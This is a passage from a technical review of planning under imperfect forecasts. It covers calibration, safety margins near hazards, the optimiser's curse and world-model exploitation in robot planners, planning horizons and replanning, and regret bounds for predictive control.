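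This can remove the crossover. Suppose a forecaster observes the target's last position and can predict part of its next movement. The forecast is then $0.8\,w_{t-1}$ plus the predictable part, and $s^2$ is the variance of the unpredictable part, which can't exceed 0.36, the variance of the whole movement. As the forecaster gets worse, the loss from following the forecast rises from 0 to at most 0.36, which it reaches when the forecaster has no information beyond the last position, so the planner's curve meets the observation-only policy's curve but never goes above it.

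Up to $s = 0.6$, following the forecast performs equally well under both structures. Only the noisy reading can go beyond $s = 0.6$, because an experimenter can add any amount of noise to the true values. In a problem like this one, adding enough noise will always produce a crossover, but a forecaster who made sensible use of the latest observation would never produce such a bad forecast.

Experimenters often generate forecasts this way. The battery experiment described earlier, for example, multiplied true prices by random factors. Nguyen added uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to the true disturbances, with $\varepsilon$ as high as 1. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the noise has a variance of one third, while the disturbances had a variance of at most 0.2. A planner that assumed every disturbance would be zero should therefore have done better on average than one that followed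 the forecast.

In their balloon experiment, Pasetsky and colleagues instead made the winds deviate further from the forecast. If those deviations average to zero, the forecast remains calibrated, so the structure of the noise alone doesn't explain the crossover they found. But their score, the share of time spent in range, is not a quadratic cost, so certainty equivalence doesn't guarantee that treating the forecast as true is optimal.

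A forecast can also be calibrated without being the conditional mean. Suppose a forecast always places the target at 0, its long-run average. It is calibrated because the target does average 0, but following it gives a loss of 1. The observation-only policy has a loss of 0.36 because it uses the last position, which the forecast omits. A crossover can therefore return whenever a planner follows a forecast that omits something the planner has observed.

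Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, treats the mean given everything the controller has observed as the ideal forecast. Errors can average zero across all occasions with the same forecast and still bias the controller's estimate of how well its plan will do, because the effect of an error depends on the state and the action. For instance, a demand forecast might be too high when a battery is nearly full and too low when it is nearly empty. These errors could cancel out in a standard calibration test but not in the battery's costs. But a biased estimate doesn't always lead to a worse plan. In Preciado's quadratic example, an error in the forecast of the squared disturbance changes the plan's estimated value without changing which action looks best.

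Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to a forecast's value. *Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control* (Lin, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier guarantees for depending on the size of the errors while ignoring how predictions and disturbances vary together. It defines *prediction power* as how much the cost falls when a controller uses predictions optimally instead of ignoring them. In the tracking example, a noisy reading with $s = 0.6$ and a forecast of $0.8\,w_{t-1}$ both have a mean squared error of 0.36. The reading has a prediction power of 0.18, because the best use of it lowers the cost from 0.36 to 0.18. The forecast's prediction power is zero, because the controller can already work it out from the last position.

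### Hard limits and one-sided losses

With a quadratic cost, missing the target by one metre to the left is penalised as much as missing it by one metre to the right. Near a hazard, the direction of the error matters. A ship that passes a storm one kilometre further away than it needed to wastes a little fuel, but a ship that passes one kilometre too close could sink.

The shortest route around an obstacle touches its edge, so a planner that treats a storm forecast as exact will tend to send a ship along the forecast edge of the storm. If the actual edge is equally likely to be on either side of the forecast one, the ship will be inside the storm at that point half of the time. Halving the forecast error halves how far into the storm the ship typically goes, but it still enters half of the time.

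The planner can reduce the risk by keeping a margin $m$ between its route and the forecast edge. Let $e$ be the distance by which the storm extends beyond its forecast edge, and suppose that $e$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The ship enters the storm when $e$ is greater than $m$, which has probability

$$P(e > m) = 1 - \Phi(m/s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a violation rate of 1%, $\Phi(m/s)$ has to be 0.99, so

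$$m = \Phi^{-1}(0.99)\,s \approx 2.33\,s$$

With a standard deviation of 10 km, the ship needs a margin of about 23 km. Other violation rates require different margins:

| Violation rate | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 1.28 s |
| 5% | 1.64 s |
| 1% | 2.33 s |
| 0.1% | 3.09 s |

The calculation assumes that the error is centred on zero once the forecast is known. If the forecast is a noisy reading, the planner should first convert it to a conditional mean and then add a margin based on the remaining error.

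The $2.33s$ margin also covers only one moment. If the ship follows the edge for 50 steps with independent errors, a 1% risk at each step gives a 39% chance of entering the storm at least once. Keeping the total risk to 1% would take a margin of about $3.54s$. If the error were identical at every step, $2.33s$ would still be enough, so choosing the margin requires knowing how errors are related over time as well as how large they are.

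The result is also sensitive to the assumed distribution. If the real standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a margin meant to give a 1% violation rate gives about 12%. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, Cantelli's inequality requires a margin of $9.95s$ to guarantee a rate of at most 1%. Assuming normal errors allows a much smaller margin, but extreme errors may be more common than a normal distribution implies.

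The 1% target is itself a choice, which a planner can replace with explicit costs. Suppose that each unit of margin costs 1, entering the storm costs 100, and $s$ is 1. The total expected cost is

$$m + 100\,[1-\Phi(m)]$$

The expected cost is lowest, at 3.05, with a margin of about 2.7, which gives a violation rate of 0.33%. With no margin, the expected cost would be 50.

Losses can also be greater on one side of the forecast than the other without a sudden jump. Suppose a shop pays 9 for each unit it is short and 1 for each unit left over, as in the earlier stock example, but sells for only a single period. Leaving aside the price of the stock itself, the shop should raise its order until the chance of running short falls to 10%, because at that point the expected saving from one more unit equals the expected cost of having it left over. If demand is normally distributed around the forecast,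 the best order is $1.28s$ above the forecast. The expected cost of shortages and leftovers is then about $1.75s$, compared with $3.99s$ if the shop orders exactly the forecast amount.

In each of these cases, the planner could use a single number, but the right number depends on the costs. With a quadratic cost, it is the mean. For the shop, it is the 90th percentile of demand, and for a ship that accepts a 1% risk, it is the 99th percentile of the storm's edge. If a forecaster reports only the mean, the shop and the ship don't get the percentiles they need.

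Better forecasts still help near a hazard because they allow smaller margins. Suppose the target in the tracking example were a hazard whose movements were normally distributed. To keep the violation rate on one side to 1%, a controller that relied only on the last position would need a margin of 1.40. A controller that also used a correctly weighted noisy reading with $s = 0.6$ would need 0.99.

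Margins also rule out some routes. If two storms are 40 km apart and the forecast error for each has a standard deviation of 10 km, a ship halfway between them has a margin of 20 km, or two standard deviations, on each side. With independent normal errors, its chance of entering at least one storm is about 4.5%, and no route through the gap can meet a 1% limit. The ship would have to go around or wait for a better forecast.

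## How optimisation picks out the forecast's errors

The margins in the storm example were for a single route. A planner that compares many routes is also subject to the optimiser's curse, since forecast errors often make the best-looking route look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, writing about decision analysts who estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the recommended alternative is, on average, worse than predicted.

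### The best-looking plan

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three plans are all worth 0. The estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate looks, on average, 0.85 better than it is. This average overestimate is 1.54 with 10 plans and 2.51 with 100. It grows slowly after that, reaching about 3.85 with 10,000.

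The bias doesn't depend on the errors being normal. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of plan $i$, let $V_i$ be an unbiased estimate of it, and let $i^*$ be the plan with the highest estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i V_i\right] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}[V_i] = \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}]$$

The first inequality is Jensen's, which also showed that perfect information never has a negative value. In that case, the larger side was a result that someone who knew the future would achieve, but here it is only the result that the planner predicts. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for decisions fitted to data and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

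The bias also makes safety margins less effective. Suppose a ship can pass any one of ten storms, all the same size, and the forecast of each storm's edge has an independent random error. The ship takes the route that looks shortest, which passes the storm whose size the forecast underestimates most. A margin of $2.33s$ gives a 1% chance of entering any particular storm, but the chance of entering the chosen one is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or almost 10%.

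An overestimate is not always a loss. If all the plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the planner picks. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three plans whose true values are increasingly far apart:

| Gap between true values | Average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
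| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of an error in the simulation, the original paper reported an overestimate of 0.22 for a gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 2. The corrected figures show that a planner can choose well even when it predicts its results badly.

### When more search leads to worse choices

The curse does more damage when some plans are harder to judge than others. Suppose a planner knows that one plan is worth 1. It also considers $N$ other plans, which are all worth 0, but its estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks a worthless plan whenever at least one of these estimates is above 1, which has probability

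$$1 - \Phi(1)^N \approx 1 - 0.841^N$$

| Number of worthless plans | Chance of choosing one | Average predicted value of the choice | Average actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 2.51 | Nearly 0 |

The predicted result improves as the planner searches more, while the actual result gets worse. A rule that ignored the estimates and always took the known plan would get 1. A balloon could face a similar choice between staying at its present altitude, where it can measure the wind, and taking one of many routes through altitudes where it has only a forecast.

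These calculations assume independent errors. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the overestimate among equally good plans is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, the figure for 100 plans falls from 2.51 to 1.25. An error that all the plans share doesn't change which of them looks best, but it can affect a comparison with a plan that doesn't share it. For instance, if all $N$ worthless plans had exactly the same error, the chance of choosing one would be 16% however many there were.

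Plans that use the same forecast usually share some of their errors. A thousand slight variations on one route pass through nearly the same winds, so they count as far fewer than a thousand independent plans. But most planners repeatedly adjust the plans that score well, which can lead them towards large errors faster than random sampling would.

### Search in learned world models

Most of the recent evidence comes from *world models*, which are programs trained to predict how a scene will change if a robot takes certain actions. They mainly mispredict the effects of actions, rather than processes the robot doesn't affect, such as wind. However, either kind of error can make a plan look better than it is, and a planner that simply picks the plan with the best predicted outcome can favour such plans. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

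Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy above a better one. For problems with finitely many states and actions, where policies may choose actions at random, they prove that a model which distinguishes between policies at all must either rank every pair correctly or reverse at least one. The reversal may be tiny, though. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the effective planning horizon is 10 steps, and the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most 1%. By their bound, the worse policy's predicted advantage and its true shortfall can't both exceed about 0.83, out of a possible total reward of 10.

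Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured exploitation in a planner that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze using camera images. The planner starts with random action sequences and adjusts them up to 90 times, each time in the direction that lowers the predicted distance to the goal. Liu and colleagues write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its true cost minus the model's optimism, $\epsilon(a)$. Each adjustment then follows the direction

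$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a) + \nabla \epsilon(a)$$

The first term improves the plan, and the second makes the prediction more optimistic. To see which one dominated, they stopped the search at several points, carried out the plans in the simulator from 720 saved states, and measured how far the results were from the target:

| Adjustments | Actual error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
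| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

The predicted error fell throughout the search, but the gap between predicted and actual error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Most of the later search therefore lowered only the predicted error.

The same model could still compare other plans. At 300 saved states, Liu and colleagues took eight plans from each of several sources and checked how often the model identified the best of the eight. It did so 27% of the time for action sequences recorded in the training data, about twice the 12.5% expected by chance, but only 12% of the time for plans produced by the 90-step search. Part of this drop may be because the searched plans were closer in quality and so harder to rank. But the average gap between actual and predicted error was also much larger for the searched plans, 17.4 compared with 1.9.

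Liu and colleagues then trained a separate program to propose plans aimed at the goal and used the world model to choose among them. Carrying out a single proposal without comparing it to others solved 44.7% of the maze tasks. Choosing among 100 or more proposals at each level of the planner solved 78.7%, compared with 67.6% for the original search. Another version used fewer proposals but adjusted them five times, with a penalty for moving far from the original plan, and solved 89.1%. All of these planners used the same world models, so comparing plans was useful even though long searches exploited the models' errors.

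Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, developed a test for whether a planner failed because it searched too little or because its predictions were wrong. They took a plan known to work and scored it with the planner's predicted cost. If this plan scored better than every plan the planner had tried, the search had missed a good plan. If not, prediction errors had made a worse plan look at least as good.

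In PushT, where the task is to push a T-shaped block to a target, 29 of one planner's 34 failures were due to insufficient search. In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 of its failures were due to wrong predictions. Searching four times as many plans in Metaworld lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but the planner solved 43 tasks instead of 45. With a second world model, the number solved rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. In PushT, the larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96 with the first model and from 68 to 70 with the second.

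The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so Jia and colleagues also kept PushT fixed and made the world models worse by storing their numbers with fewer bits. They compared a planner that began its search from recorded demonstrations with a rule that simply averaged the most relevant demonstrations and used no world model. The table shows how many of 96 new tasks each one solved:

| Precision of the world model | Planner with first model | Planner with second model | Averaged demonstrations |
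|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 86 | 85 | 53 |
| 6 bits | 57 | 85 | 53 |
| 5 bits | 44 | 86 | 53 |
| 4 bits | 6 | 67 | 53 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 1 | 53 |

This is a degradation curve with a crossover for each model. The exact crossover points are uncertain because the differences nearest to them are not statistically reliable. The planning method and tasks stayed the same throughout, so the planner must have done worse because of the worse predictions and how it used them.

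### Errors that change the decision

A planner can exploit an error only if the error changes how it ranks plans. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested this in a small grid where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are distractions, such as the position of an object that moves at random.

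Wang and colleagues added noise to the predictions of an otherwise perfect model. When the noise affected only the distractions, the planner reached the goal in 97% of runs, the same as with no added noise. When most of the noise affected the numbers that mattered, the success rate was 37%. The two models' total prediction errors differed by only 1%.

Across the 55 models compared, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25. For error in the relevant numbers alone, it was −0.84, where −1 would mean that success always fell as error rose. Small errors in the relevant numbers did no harm, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest cell. Larger errors did more harm when the planner searched further ahead, partly because noise accumulates over the predicted steps.

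Which errors matter also depends on the task. One distraction was a colour that never changed within a run. In a second task, this colour determined which of two goals was safe, and entering the other ended the run with a penalty. A model with noisy predictions of the colour succeeded in 97% of runs in the first task but only 82% in the second. A model with slightly more total error, caused by noise in a different distraction, succeeded in 97% of runs in both tasks.

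The planner in this experiment was designed to ignore the distractions, so noise in them could not harm it. A planner working from camera images might not ignore them so completely. The measure of relevant error also failed to predict success for some models that Wang and colleagues trained from data. The model with the lowest relevant error succeeded in only 4% of runs. Another model was trained on so few examples of the agent picking up the key that it didn't predict the agent would be carrying it afterwards. It never succeeded, although its average errors were small. An average over all situations can hide an error in a rare event that every successful plan depends on.

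### A check on implausible plans

A simple check can sometimes catch a plan that looks too good. *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot, 2026) describes a planner for marine vehicles. A language model chooses a sequence of manoeuvres, such as moving forward and then turning, and an optimiser uses a world model to work out how long each should last. After each manoeuvre, the planner measures the vehicle's actual state and optimises the remaining durations again.

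If the vehicle has drifted into a state unlike those in the training data, the world model may wrongly predict that a much shorter plan will reach the goal. The planner therefore keeps its old plan if the new one would take less than half the time remaining in the old one. On an underwater slalom course, the vehicle reached the goal in 100% of simulated trials with this check and 10% without it.

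Each planner had only ten trials on each course, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. A version that never replanned also reached every goal, so replanning without the check was much worse than not replanning. The check assumes only that the remaining time should not suddenly halve, so it needs no estimate of the forecast's accuracy. It would wrongly reject a real shortcut that saved that much time, and it can't detect an overrated plan of normal length.

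### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates before comparing them. Suppose that plans of a certain kind have true values with a mean of 0 and a variance of $\tau^2$, and that estimates of them have independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$. If both are normally distributed, the expected value of a plan with estimate $V$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid V] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,V$$

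This moves, or *shrinks*, the estimate towards the average for plans of that kind. The controller in the tracking example weighted its noisy reading in the same way. The shrunk estimate is the conditional mean of the plan's value, so picking the plan with the highest one introduces no bias. Whatever the estimates turn out to be, the chosen plan is worth its shrunk estimate on average.

In the example with one plan known to be worth 1, the other plans were all worth 0, so $\tau^2$ was zero. A planner that knew this would shrink all of their estimates to 0 and take the known plan, however many others it considered. Now suppose that the uncertain plans really do vary, with a variance of 1, and that the errors also have a variance of 1. The planner should halve each estimate before comparing it with the known plan:

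| Number of uncertain plans | Average result with raw estimates | Average result with shrunk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

With shrunk estimates, considering more plans always helps, and the planner never does worse on average than it would by taking the known plan. With 100 plans, both methods almost always choose the same plan, but the raw estimates predict an average result of 3.55, twice the actual one. Shrinking all the uncertain estimates by the same proportion doesn't change their order, so it affects the choice only when the planner compares them with something it can judge more accurately.

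The curse is therefore a reason not to take the best estimate at face value, but a planner that corrects its estimates properly can do so without limiting its search. The correction has to be right, however. If the uncertain plans were all worthless and the planner still assumed a variance of 1, it would choose one of them whenever an estimate exceeded 2. With 100 such plans, this would happen 90% of the time.

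Choosing how much to shrink the estimates is also hard, because their errors are rarely the same size for every plan. Jia and colleagues note that world models predict well near their training data and worse away from it. A planner that shrinks every estimate by the same proportion will correct too little for the unusual plans that a long search tends to find. The penalty in *CriticJEPA* for moving far from a proposed plan is a rough remedy, since it keeps the search close to the kinds of plans in the training data.

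## Planning horizon, error growth and replanning

The errors in a plan also depend on how far ahead the planner looks. A longer horizon lets it prepare for events it would otherwise miss, but also requires it to use more distant forecasts, which are usually less accurate.

Suppose a battery's owner can sell one unit of energy for 50 now, and the price is forecast to be slightly lower for the next five hours and then 90 in six hours. A planner that looks three hours ahead sells now. One that looks six hours ahead waits, and earns an extra 40 if the forecast is right. If the price turns out to be 30, it earns 20 less than it would have by selling now. The planner with the shorter horizon can't make this mistake because it doesn't use the six-hour forecast.

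A short horizon can also make good forecasts useless. This happened in the school staffing simulation when training took longer than the controllers' planning horizon.

### When the average is better than the forecast

Consider a target whose position at each step is independent of its earlier positions, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A controller chooses a position for each future step and pays the squared distance to the target. It has a forecast for every step, but the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.1 one step ahead, 0.2 two steps ahead, and so on. Following the forecast for $k$ steps ahead costs $0.01k^2$ on average, while going to the long-run average position always costs 0.25:

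| Steps ahead | Cost of following the forecast | Cost of using the long-run average | Cost of weighting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.200 |

After step 5, the raw forecast is worse than the long-run average, but it still contains some information, as the last column shows. At step 10, the best weight on the forecast is 0.2, which lowers the cost from 0.25 to 0.20.

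Over a ten-step plan, the total loss is 3.85 if the planner follows every forecast, 2.50 if it ignores them all, 1.80 if it follows the first five and then uses the average, and 1.22 if it weights each forecast correctly. Following every forecast is worse than ignoring them all only because it gives the tenth forecast as much weight as the first.

These forecasts are noisy readings. If they were conditional means instead, the standard deviation of their errors would never exceed 0.5, and following them further ahead would do no harm in this problem.

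### Committing to a plan or replanning

The totals above are for a planner that makes one plan and carries out all ten steps. Suppose it instead makes a new plan every few steps, with new forecasts each time. The forecast for a given step then improves as that step gets closer:

| Steps carried out before replanning | Average cost per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.385 |

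A policy that ignores the forecasts has a loss of 0.25 per step. The same planner with the same forecaster can do much better or much worse than this, depending on how often it replans.

Replanning also lets the planner respond to what has already happened. Suppose a current pushes a boat away from its mooring, and at each step the planner tries to cancel the next push. If it commits to ten actions in advance, its forecast errors add up. If those errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5, the boat's distance from the mooring after ten steps has a standard deviation of 1.58. A planner that measures the boat's position before each action can correct its earlier errors, so the standard deviation stays at 0.5.

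Replanning helps less when the forecast is biased. Suppose the forecast overestimates every push by 0.3 units. After ten steps, the committed planner is 3 units from the mooring. The replanning planner is 0.3 units away after every step, because each new forecast has the same bias. To remove this error, it would have to estimate the bias from its past misses and correct the forecast.

Replanning also can't undo an action. A reservoir operator who releases water because of a forecast storm can't get it back if the storm misses, and a better forecast the next day only helps manage the water that is left. In problems like this, a wrong long-range forecast can cause a permanent loss even if the planner updates it every hour.

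Other errors are reversible in principle, but the controller is too weak to reverse them quickly. If an unexpected current carries a boat 2 km off course and its engine can recover only 0.2 km per hour, returning takes ten hours, even with perfect forecasts from then on. A balloon without a propeller may not be able to return until the wind at some altitude blows in a useful direction.

Replanning can even make things worse, as it did for the underwater vehicle that replanned without a plausibility check.

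### A regret bound for receding-horizon control

Zhang and colleagues analysed the trade-off between foresight and error for a linear system with quadratic costs. At each step, their receding-horizon planner receives forecasts of the disturbances over the next $W$ steps. It represents everything beyond this window by a fixed final cost, which in effect assumes that there will be no more disturbances. Up to constants that depend on the system, its regret over a whole run is at most about

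$$\gamma_0^{2W}\Big(\|x_1\|^2+\sum_t\|d_t\|^2\Big)\;+\;\sum_t\sum_{k=0}^{W}\rho^{k}\,\|e_{t+k|t}\|^2$$

Here $x_1$ is the starting state, $d_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$, and $e_{t+k|t}$ is the error in the forecast made at time $t$ for $k$ steps later. Both $\gamma_0$ and $\rho$ are between 0 and 1.

The term before the plus sign is the loss from not looking far enough ahead. It is proportional to the total size of the disturbances and shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer. With exact forecasts it is the only loss, so a fairly short window can come close to the performance possible with perfect information.

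The rest is the loss from forecast errors, and each extra step in the window adds to it. The factor $\rho^k$ gives distant errors less weight, because the planner will have time to respond before they matter. The value of $\rho$ reflects how quickly the controlled system recovers from a disturbance. An error ten steps ahead has 11% of the weight of an immediate one if $\rho$ is 0.8, and 60% if $\rho$ is 0.95.

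The bound limits the regret without giving its actual size, so its minimum isn't necessarily the best horizon. In a simple case, however, one can calculate the best horizon directly. Zhang and colleagues show that regret is a quadratic function of the differences between the planner's actions and the ones it would have taken with full knowledge of the future. The ideal action gives some weight to each future disturbance. Suppose the disturbances are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the forecast errors are also independent and grow by 0.1 per step, as before. Leaving a forecast out of the plan replaces it with 0, the average disturbance. The table shows the average squared error in the action for two systems:

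| Forecast steps used | Weight halves with each step | Weight falls by 10% with each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0833 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.0233 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.0102 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.0074 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.0074 | 0.94 |
| No limit | 0.0074 | 2.14 |

In both systems, the best horizon is four or five steps. In the first, looking much further ahead does almost no harm, because distant forecasts barely affect the present action. In the second, a planner with an unlimited horizon does twice as badly as one without forecasts, even though it replans at every step. The second case applies to controllers that are slow to correct their errors and so have to act early.

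The bound requires the planner to know exactly how the system responds to its actions and what the costs will be within the window, and its actions must be able to stabilise the system. It also requires that states and actions have no limits, so it doesn't cover a hazard that the controller must avoid or a battery that can run out.

*Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general analysis. It compares each action with the one that a planner with full knowledge of the future would take from the same state, which separates a new mistake from the effects of earlier ones. If the state is close to the ideal path, the next mistake is small, and if past mistakes were small, the state stays close to the ideal path. The proof combines these facts to show that errors do not build up.

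The results of Lin and colleagues extend to nonlinear systems and to limits on states and actions only if the prediction errors are small enough. They allow errors of any size only if the system is linear, it has no such limits, and the errors affect only the disturbances. The guarantees are therefore weakest for large errors near a hard limit, where a planner's forecasts are most likely to cause serious harm.

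### The Bellman–Jensen gap

Lu and colleagues study problems with finitely many states and actions, where the system need not be linear. They ask how much better a policy can do with predictions than the best policy without them.

Without predictions, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses an action and then finds out what happens. The value of acting optimally from state $s_0$ is therefore a nested series of maximums and averages:

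$$\max_{a_0}\Big[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\max_{a_1}\big[r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\max_{a_2}[\dots]\big]\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. A prediction of the next transition lets the decision-maker see the outcome before choosing, which moves one average outside the maximum next to it. By Jensen's inequality, this can't lower the value. With perfect knowledge of the whole future, every average moves outside every maximum. The *Bellman–Jensen gap* is the difference between the value with this knowledge and the value with no predictions. It is the expected value of perfect information for a whole sequence of decisions.

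Suppose someone can take a guaranteed reward of 0.4 at each step or gamble on a reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without predictions, they should gamble and get 0.5 on average. Knowing each result in advance raises the average to 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.95, that gain of 0.2 per step is worth 4 in total. Predicting one step at a time is enough to get the full gain, because no choice affects later ones. With a battery, selling energy now leaves less to sell later, so longer predictions can add more.

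Their main theorem limits how far the best policy with imperfect predictions can fall short of perfect foresight. The shortfall is at most the sum of three losses. The first comes from predicting only $K$ steps ahead:

$$\frac{C_1\,\gamma^K\sqrt{K\log|\mathcal{A}|}}{(1-\gamma)^{6/5}(1-\gamma^{2K})}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $C_1$ is a constant. This loss falls to zero as $K$ grows. With a discount factor of 0.95, predicting four steps ahead instead of one halves the loss.

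The loss from prediction errors is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\gamma^j}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^K)}\,\epsilon_j$$

where $\epsilon_j$ measures the distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state at step $j$. Later errors have less weight. If the error is the same at every step, the sum is $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which doesn't depend on the horizon.

This part of the bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.95 it equals $380\,\epsilon$, but rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, so the total discounted reward can't exceed 20. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing once $\epsilon$ is above about 0.053.

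The remaining loss arises when some actions have outcomes that nobody can predict:

$$C_2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sqrt{\theta_{\max}^2\log\big(|\mathcal{A}|^{t+1}-|\mathcal{A}^-|^{t+1}+1\big)}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}^-|$ is the number of actions with predictable outcomes, and $\theta_{\max}$ measures how much rewards vary. If all the actions are predictable, the logarithm is zero and so is the loss. Lu and colleagues give the example of a large electricity user. The market price is fairly predictable when the user buys little, because small purchases barely affect it, but large purchases move the price and the forecast no longer applies.

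A planner could use predictions by treating every possible prediction as part of the state, but this creates far too many states. With only ten states and five actions, a one-step prediction already has at least $10^{50}$ possible combinations. Lu and colleagues' method, BOLA (Bayesian Offline Learning with Online Adaptation), avoids this by averaging over predictions in advance. It first estimates how much each state is worth to a planner that will receive predictions of a known quality. To choose an action, it plans over the $K$ predicted steps and adds the estimated value of the final state.

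In 20 randomly generated problems, predicting four steps ahead raised the expected reward by 5.43% from the lowest-value starting state and 2.75% from the highest-value one. Lu and colleagues suggest that predictions help more in bad states because the agent can use them to reach better ones.

### The wind-storage test

Lu and colleagues also tested their approach on a simulated wind farm, using Californian data from 2020 at five-minute intervals. The farm pays a penalty when its output doesn't match the amount of power it has committed to deliver. It can reduce the mismatch by charging or discharging a 10 kWh battery by up to 2 kWh per step.

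With accurate forecasts, savings increased as the horizon went from one step to four, and the first step added the most. Savings fell roughly linearly as forecast error increased, and longer horizons were more sensitive to errors. At a relative error of 30%, planners at every horizon still had lower costs than a baseline policy without forecasts.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead*, which reused the test in 2026, describes the planner in the original experiment as certainty-equivalent, although BOLA is designed to account for forecast error. The result therefore may not be evidence that modelling the error prevents a crossover. That planner also gave no value to energy left in the battery at the end of the horizon. The baseline policy assumed that the current price and mismatch would never change. A policy based on how wind and prices usually change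 could have closed some or all of the gap without a forecast.

The type of noise also matters. The 2026 version of the test multiplies true values by $1+\sigma\varepsilon$, the formula given earlier. A forecast then has the wrong sign, with a surplus in place of a shortfall or the reverse, only if the random draw $\varepsilon$ is below $-1/\sigma$. At 30% noise, this happens about once in 2,300 forecasts. If Lu and colleagues generated their errors in the same way, their planner almost always had the correct sign, which is much of the information needed to decide whether to charge the battery. At 100% noise, the forecast would have the wrong sign 16% of the time.

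### Separating replanning from modelling the error

BOLA carries out all $K$ steps of each plan before making another. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that replanning after every step could work better and leave it to future work. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* addresses this problem.

The paper proves that planning optimally with this kind of rolling prediction is NP-hard for any fixed discount factor and two or more steps of lookahead, so no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. It therefore proposes an approximate method called RPTAS. Before acting, RPTAS draws a small sample of possible forecasts and calculates how much each state is worth under every combination of them. At each step, it plans with the real forecast, uses these values for what comes afterwards, and carries out one action. For the wind farm, with eight sampled forecasts,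 three steps of lookahead and 2,100 basic states, it had to calculate about 1.1 million values.

The paper compared four controllers:

| Controller | Models the forecast error | Replans after every step | Values the state at the end of its plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLA, as run in the original experiment | No | No | No |
| MPC | No | Yes | No |
| BOLA-Bayes, based on the published description of BOLA | Yes | No | Yes |
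| RPTAS | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Controllers that model forecast error combine each forecast with how often prices and mismatches have followed one another in past data. As with the weighted rule in the tracking example, a noisier forecast has less influence.

Each controller received forecasts one, two or three steps ahead, at ten noise levels from 0% to 100%. The test covered 3,000 five-minute steps, or about ten days, and every controller faced the same ten sets of random forecast errors. The paper also included the policy that performs best without forecasts under its estimated model of wind and prices, which is a fairer comparison than the original baseline.

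The paper concludes that RPTAS performed substantially better than the existing algorithms. But unlike MPC, RPTAS both models the forecast error and assigns a value to the energy left in the battery, so comparing the two can't show how much each difference contributed. BOLA and MPC are the only pair that differ solely in replanning. RPTAS and BOLA-Bayes both model the error, but the paper warns that they calculate future value differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of replanning.

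The test also leaves out one of the main benefits of replanning, because the forecast for a given date doesn't improve as the date approaches. The controller receives the exact value only when the date arrives. RPTAS and BOLA-Bayes also had the advantage of being given the true noise level, which a real controller would have to estimate.

### Restoring power after a storm

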